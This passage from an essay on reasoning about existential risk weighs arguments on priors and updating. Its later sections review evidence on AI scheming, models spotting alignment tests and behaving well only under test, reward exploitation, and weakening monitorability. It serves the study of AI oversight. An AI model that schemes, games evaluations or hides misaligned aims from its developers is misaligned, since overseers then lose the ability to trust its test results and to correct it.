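where *m* is the average true value in the group, *v* is the variance of the true values, a measure of how widely they are spread, and *e* is the variance of the errors. Imagine scoring dangers on a scale where the average danger is 0 and the variance is 1, and suppose that one danger gets an estimated score of 2. If the errors also have a variance of 1, the corrected score is 2 × 1/2 = 1.0. If the danger is harder to analyse and the errors have a variance of 4, the corrected score is 2 × 1/5 = 0.4.

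The correction can reverse a ranking. A danger that is easier to analyse, with an estimate of 1 and an error variance of 1, has a corrected score of 0.5, which places it above the speculative danger, whose original estimate was twice as high.

Garfinkel's prediction can survive this correction, because the correction pulls the estimate for a speculative danger towards the average for its group, which is 10% in his argument. If the group also includes honeybee collapse and hundreds of similar proposals, the average is much lower. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which uses the whole set of cases to help estimate the average and the spread. Someone still has to decide which cases belong in the set. People who pick the half-dozen most plausible dangers from a long list by first impressions have already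 selected the highest of many noisy estimates, so 10% is reasonable only if it allows for that selection.

### Whether earlier false alarms should lower the worry

The philosopher David Thorstad, interviewed by Pierson and Gibert on their podcast *Bio(un)ethical* (*#18 David Thorstad*, 2025), thinks that estimates of existential risk are far too high. He objects, among other things, to a pattern he calls "regression to the inscrutable", in which effective altruists place increasing confidence in the risks that are hardest to study with evidence and science.

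Pierson put to Thorstad a view close to Garfinkel's, that any remaining worry should be mostly about dangers that nobody can assess well. Thorstad agreed that if existential risk is substantial, it must come from those dangers. But he thought that when the more plausible stories failed, people should have lowered their credence in the less plausible ones "pretty heavily, too".

Gibert compared the problem to a book whose author believes each sentence but expects at least one to be false. Thorstad answered that if we know exactly one of fifty sentences is false, and we find that forty-nine are true, we should conclude that the last is false. But if we don't know that any is false, finding forty-nine true is a reason to trust the fiftieth. He thinks existential risk is like the second case, because we have no independent evidence that one of the dangers must be real.

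Suppose a person begins with 10% credence in each of ten dangers, and researchers then show that nine are harmless.

| What the person assumes at the start | Credence in the tenth danger afterwards |
|---|---|
| Exactly one of the ten dangers is real | 100% |
| Each danger has its own 10% chance, independent of the others | 10% |
| Dangers like these prove real either 2% or 18% of the time, and both rates are equally likely | about 5% |

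Garfinkel's argument follows the second row. Thorstad's follows the third, in which the nine harmless dangers are evidence that the lower rate is correct. How far credence should fall depends on how much the dangers have in common. Thorstad's examples include earthquakes, supervolcanoes and asteroids, and humanity's resilience to these is weak evidence about machines that might outthink us. Nuclear war and climate change are more relevant, since people also cause them, but they are only two cases. Thorstad is probably right that credence should fall, but a handful of dissimilar cases can't justify a very large drop.

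He therefore also needs a low starting credence, and he argued for one from base rates. Many species survive for millions of years, and he could name only one mammal species that disease had driven extinct, a rat confined to a single island. Gibert recalled that Thorstad, if forced to give a number, would put existential risk a couple of orders of magnitude below Ord's total of 1 in 6 for the century. The record of other species is good evidence about natural dangers but much weaker evidence about new technologies, because no other animal has engineered a virus or built an AI system.

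Pierson objected that many other people give fairly high numbers. In surveys, ordinary Americans and Chinese people put the risk between 1 in 20 and 1 in 7, experts put it at about 1 in 20 this century, and forecasters with strong track records put it at about 1 in 100. Thorstad replied that the answers vary so widely that they probably contain little information, and that averaging them pushes the overall estimate up. If nine people say 0.01% and one says 10%, the mean is about 1%, a hundred times what most of them believe. This is a good reason to distrust a mean, but it doesn't explain a high median, which a single extreme answer can't shift much.

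### Why a tiny credence also needs defending

Thorstad wrote that people who give a nontrivial probability to a strong and implausible claim should support it with extensive argument. The philosopher Richard Chappell replied that reasonable people disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with. He found many of Thorstad's own assumptions about what deserves a negligible credence "extremely strong and antecedently implausible". For instance, Thorstad seemed to him to assume that people could not possibly settle other star systems within the next two thousand years. Chappell couldn't imagine being so confident about the limits of technology even a few centuries ahead.

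The dispute was mainly about whether existential risk will fall sharply if humanity gets through the next few centuries, but the same problem comes up with any disputed prior. Chappell thinks that neither side may treat its starting point as the default and demand that the other do all the persuading. He also distinguishes thinking that something won't happen from thinking that it can be ignored. For example, most people insure their house even though they don't expect it to burn down.

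Thorstad told Pierson and Gibert that precise probabilities can mislead when people are very uncertain, and that ranges or scenarios may serve better. Chappell argues that people who decline to give any probability in effect give the danger zero weight. That argument is weak against someone who offers a range, since a decision-maker can still learn something from a range of 0.1% to 10%. It works better against someone who gives no number and then acts as though the danger didn't exist.

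An exchange on Chappell's post *The basic argument for AI safety* shows how hard it is to agree on a starting credence. The post argues that reasonable uncertainty should allow at least a 1% chance of superintelligent AI within five years. A commenter objected that a reasonable prior for any single decade is very small, because there are so many decades in which it might happen. Chappell replied that superintelligence is more likely to arrive in a decade that has already seen extraordinary progress, and in which a fair number of experts think that more such progress could soon produce it.

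Neither a person who starts at 10% nor one who starts at 1 in 1,000 can look up the right credence. The 10% estimate can be roughly checked against a few dozen comparable dangers, if anyone can find that many, but checking the 1 in 1,000 estimate would take thousands.

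## What the argument means for work on AI risk

Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that misaligned AI is a major risk still has to decide what to work on. Garfinkel thought it was coherent to work on AI risk while expecting the worry to look excessive later, and a short calculation shows why.

### Working on an unresolved 10%

Suppose that a year of one person's work on a danger lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in a million if the danger is a major risk, and achieves nothing if it isn't. Suppose also that researchers have largely ruled out one danger, so the estimated probability that it is a major risk has fallen to 0.1%. They have been unable to determine whether a second danger is a major risk, so its probability remains at 10%.

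| | Cleared danger | Unresolved danger |
|---|---|---|
| Credence that it is a major risk | 0.1% | 10% |
| Benefit of a year's work if it is | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million |
| Expected benefit | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 10 million |

The person's year is worth a hundred times as much if spent on the unresolved danger, but it will probably achieve nothing, because there is a 90% chance that the danger isn't a major risk.

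The comparison assumes that work is equally useful in both cases, which is doubtful. People who understand a danger too poorly to tell whether it is real will often not know how to reduce it either. If only one project in fifty aimed at the unresolved danger does any good, the advantage of working on it shrinks from a hundredfold to twofold. If those projects also cost three times as much, working on the cleared danger becomes the better choice. Some projects might make matters worse. A cleared danger can also do enormous harm short of an existential catastrophe, as climate change does, and many people work on climate change for that reason alone.

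Research that brings clarity has a value of its own. Imagine a team that can do safety work on AI, worth 10 units if AI is a major risk and nothing otherwise, or other work that is worth 2 units in any case. At 10% credence the AI work is worth 1 unit on average, so the team should do the other work. But if the team could first learn for certain whether AI is a major risk, it would switch to AI in the one case out of ten where that pays:

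0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8

The answer is therefore worth up to 0.8 units, even to a team that would otherwise have ignored AI. It is worth much less to a team with no good alternative. If the team's other work is worth only 0.05 units, it should work on AI anyway, and learning the truth adds 0.045 units. These figures assume that the research succeeds, and with a one in ten chance of success they fall by a factor of ten.

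### Worry can rise before it falls

Garfinkel's person, who puts the risk at 10%, should think they will probably worry less once the risk is better understood. Joe Carlsmith's *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) is about people who may secretly expect to worry more. Carlsmith had noticed that many people became much more worried when a new system such as GPT-4 came out, although anyone could have predicted that AI would improve. People who expect to be more worried later, on average, are breaking the expected-credence rule and should be more worried now.

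Garfinkel illustrates the mistake with GPT-6, which was a hypothetical future model at the time. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart", and would put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their estimate today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. But because a distant system doesn't feel real, they may answer 10% today and then jump to 50% when the system they expected arrives.

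Carlsmith thinks he made this kind of mistake himself. In an earlier report, he estimated a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that anyone would build sufficiently advanced AI agents by then. These estimates imply that, once such agents existed, he would put the chance of catastrophe at about 8% (5/65). But when he imagined facing machines better than humans at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be considerably more frightened than an 8% chance would warrant, so he decided that 5% had been too low.

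This reasoning works only for people who trust their future fears. Carlsmith's counterexample is someone with a phobia of flying. They know a crash will seem much more likely once they are on board, but they shouldn't raise their estimate beforehand. Carlsmith trusts his later self about AI because he will have seen more evidence by then, and he adds that he should defer to that self equally if it is less afraid.

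The expected-credence rule also limits how likely a large rise in worry can be. If a credence *c* has probability *q* of growing to *x* times its present size, the average later credence is at least *q* × *x* × *c*. Since that average must equal *c*, *q* can be at most 1/*x*. Someone whose credence in a risk is 10% should therefore see at most a 50% chance of it ever reaching 20%, and at most a 20% chance of it ever reaching 50%.

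The limit is severe for very low credences. Carlsmith applies it to a figure of one in five million, which Thorstad once gave for AI and later called too generous. Anyone with that credence should see at most a one in ten thousand chance of ever finding evidence that lifts it above 0.2%. A sceptic may be waiting for the case for AI risk to appear in a leading scientific journal. If they see a 10% chance of that happening, and it would raise their credence to 1%, their credence must already be at least 0.1%. People who are nearly certain of catastrophe face the same limit in reverse. Someone at 99.99% should see at most a 1% chance of their credence ever falling to 99%.

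Carlsmith also describes a case, which he credits to the researcher Katja Grace, in which worry should rise first even though the feared harm will probably not happen. You are in a boat, and you think it 80% likely that there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, you will learn this from a sign after one mile. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you. Your credence that you will die therefore starts at 8% (0.8 × 10%). There is an 80% chance that you will see no sign at one mile, and your credence will then rise to 10%. It will probably drop to zero a mile later, when you find that the waterfall is small.

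Garfinkel's argument treats whether AI is a major risk as a single question, which we either get clear on or don't. In the waterfall example, that question has two parts, whether powerful AI is coming and whether it will be dangerous when it comes. Ord split the question the same way to reach his 10% estimate for AI, multiplying a 50% chance that such AI arrives by a 20% chance that humanity then loses control.

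| What a person with Ord's figures has learned | Chance of learning it | Credence in catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | | 10% |
| Such AI is not coming this century | 50% | 0% |
| Such AI is coming, but nobody knows whether it is dangerous | 50% | 20% |
| Such AI has come and humanity kept control | 40% | 0% |
| Such AI has come and humanity lost control | 10% | 100% |

The person still has a 90% chance of ending at zero, as Garfinkel's argument predicts, but there is a 50% chance that their worry will double first. Someone who has grown more worried since 2022 because powerful AI now looks certain may therefore have reasoned well without learning anything about how dangerous it is. On these figures, becoming certain of powerful AI can only raise their estimate from 10% to 20%. If it has risen to 50%, they have either found evidence about the danger itself or made an error in their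 earlier estimate or their current one.

Carlsmith points out that this pattern depends on the order in which evidence arrives. If people in the boat could hear from upstream whether the waterfall was big, they might be reassured before they reached the one-mile point. He recalls overhearing someone in 2018 who would accept empirical arguments for concern about AI but only theoretical arguments for comfort. That can't be right, because if making a bad observation would raise a credence, not making it must lower that credence.

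### Whether AI risk has become clearer since 2022

Researchers have learned a good deal about whether powerful AI is coming. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, examined how far the AI company Anthropic's models could automate AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

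It is harder to learn whether such systems will be dangerous. Much of the concern is about scheming, in which an AI system hides misaligned aims from its developers to gain power later. In the second half of 2025, *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* put the chance of scheming in the first AI systems able to speed up alignment research tenfold at about 15%, down from the roughly 25% its author "might have guessed in 2022".

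The main evidence came from reasoning models such as DeepSeek's r1, which reason at length in a "scratchpad" before answering. These models have a lot of information about how developers train AI, can reason for long enough to plan a takeover, and sometimes exploit flaws in how training rewards them. In 2022, the author would have thought scheming a real possibility in such a system. But the scratchpads showed no sign of scheming in ordinary training, even in a version of r1 whose developers had put no pressure on the scratchpad to look harmless.

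The post suggests several reasons:

- The models learn most of what they know from human writing, in which people who work hard at mathematics problems are seldom plotting anything.
- The same network produces the short answers and the long reasoning, so good behaviour in one tends to carry over to the other.
- Later training mostly teaches a model better ways of solving problems, and these have little to do with scheming.

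The author was struck that people who had reasoned about scheming from first principles had not predicted these reasons for comfort, at least publicly. But the author thinks they hardly apply to systems vastly more capable than humans, and still supports a ban on developing superintelligence.

Garfinkel would have predicted a fall in credence from 25% to 15% if the risk had become partly clearer, but this fall reflects only a little clarity. Evidence that is only about 1.9 times as likely if the systems won't scheme as if they will is enough to cause it. If a test that is right 90% of the time indicated that they won't scheme, that result would be nine times as likely if they won't as if they will, and would lower a 25% credence to under 4%.

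One commenter who had studied OpenAI's models disputed even the modest update. In training, one of those models had tried "to a truly absurd degree" to guess how developers would score it, and its reasoning had become harder to read. The author replied that these examples came from situations designed to get a model to break rules, and narrowed the claim to ordinary training. The commenter thought that r1 didn't scheme because it had no hidden long-term goals, and that models might develop such goals once developers trained them on longer tasks. On that view, r1's clean scratchpads are only weak evidence about its successors.

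The evidence is also useful only while people can read a model's reasoning and catch the model misbehaving. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. They work at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models before release. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test.

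The 96% figure makes good test results less reassuring, but it isn't evidence that the model is dangerous, since a harmless model can notice a test too. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and a test catches a dangerous model 90% of the time without ever flagging a safe one. A pass lowers the estimate to about 1%. Now suppose that a dangerous model would behave well whenever it suspected a test, and that it suspected one 96% of the time. The test would catch it only 3.6% of the time, and a pass would lower the estimate only from 10% to 9.7%. Running many tests would help if the model suspected tests at random, but not if it had learned to tell tests from real use.

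That is the worst case, because a model may notice a test and behave no differently. Researchers have to measure how much suspecting a test changes a model's behaviour to find out how far the real case falls short of the worst one. Anthropic's audit found that in 43% of transcripts Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how large the effect is, or even of whether it makes the model behave better or worse.

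Developers now write long, detailed arguments about the risk from their own models. Nobody had such arguments in 2022. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gives four grounds for thinking that its models don't have severe misaligned aims that nobody has noticed: experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models badly, how the company trained these particular models, and direct tests. Four separate arguments should allow credence in the risk to fall lower than one would. But Anthropic says that two of them make such misalignment only "somewhat unlikely", and it lists among the report's limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

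In October 2026, METR published an outside assessment of this part of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on the company's internal version of the report.

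So METR was fairly reassuring about the danger from the July models and much less so about clarity. A model too weak to cause a catastrophe is safe whatever its aims, but this reassurance disappears as models become more capable. A year earlier, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had called the risk from misaligned actions by the company's models "very low, but not fully negligible".

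Some of the existing evidence isn't public. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators extensive access but redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Even with access, METR and Anthropic's own researchers found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can't check the reasoning and have to rely on METR's judgement, which is still better than relying on the company's alone.

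Researchers know much more about current AI systems than they did in 2022, but they still can't predict with much confidence whether far more capable ones would be dangerous. Nothing seen so far should bring someone who began at 10% close to zero.

### What happened to the easier risks

If Garfinkel is right, we would expect worry about the risks that researchers can analyse to have mostly fallen. In a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord reconsidered his earlier risk estimates. He thought that the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen. For pandemics and AI, he thought some changes had raised the risk and others had lowered it.

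Climate change fits the prediction best. For forty years, scientists thought that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would probably warm the Earth by between 1.5°C and 4.5°C, with about a one in six chance of more. Because scientists have since measured this sensitivity better, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses the science for governments, has narrowed the likely range to between 2.5°C and 4°C and put the chance of more than 5°C at 5%. Most of the existential risk came from the extreme cases, so Ord became less worried.

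Ord distinguished this from a second piece of good news. The world is no longer heading for the highest emissions that scientists had considered, partly because people acted to reduce them. That change lowered the risk itself. Garfinkel's argument is only about the first kind of change, in which people learn that a risk was smaller than they had feared.

Some of the news about climate change was bad, however. In the forum discussion of *The Precipice Revisited*, a commenter pointed out that the IPCC now expects serious effects at lower temperatures than before. Someone who appears to be Ord replied that this was a serious negative update and that "mixed" might be a better summary for climate too.

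The risk from nuclear war rose instead, for reasons that have little to do with clarity about the risk. Russia invaded Ukraine, the last major arms treaty between Russia and the United States was due to expire in February 2026, and a foundation that had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear risk withdrew. Ord had rated the existential risk low partly because nobody knew how a war with the arsenals of the time could cause human extinction. He now expected those arsenals to grow, perhaps by a lot. Garfinkel's argument assumes that a danger either is or isn't a major risk and that people gradually find out which. But the danger itself can change, so an analysis that finds no major risk today can be out of date in ten years.

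People also disagree widely about the most extreme outcome of nuclear war, even though it is easier to study, with physical models and a historical record to draw on. Another commenter on Ord's talk put the yearly chance of human extinction from nuclear war at about 6 in a trillion, about 840,000 times lower than the existential risk the commenter attributed to Ord. Others replied that nobody could trust a model enough to justify such a number.

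For pandemics, Ord weighed the weak performance of health institutions during Covid against the arrival of vaccines within a year, when the previous record was ten years. For AI, he thought the race between large companies was bad and the growing interest of governments was good. He had mixed feelings about the move to language models. They learn a great deal about human values from what people write, but making them care about those values is still a problem. They also weren't inherently agents, so the scenario in his book no longer applied directly. This second reason for comfort is now weaker because developers increasingly deploy such models as agents, as Taylor and colleagues note.

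Ord gave no new figures, since he had rounded the old ones to roughly the nearest factor of ten and didn't think any of the risks had changed by that much. On those figures, the risk from AI is still a hundred times the risk from nuclear war. But that ratio doesn't determine where one more person would do the most good. Ord thought that people working on nuclear risk might now make the difference between a dramatic rise in the number of warheads and a mild one, at a time when many of them were having to leave the field for lack of money.
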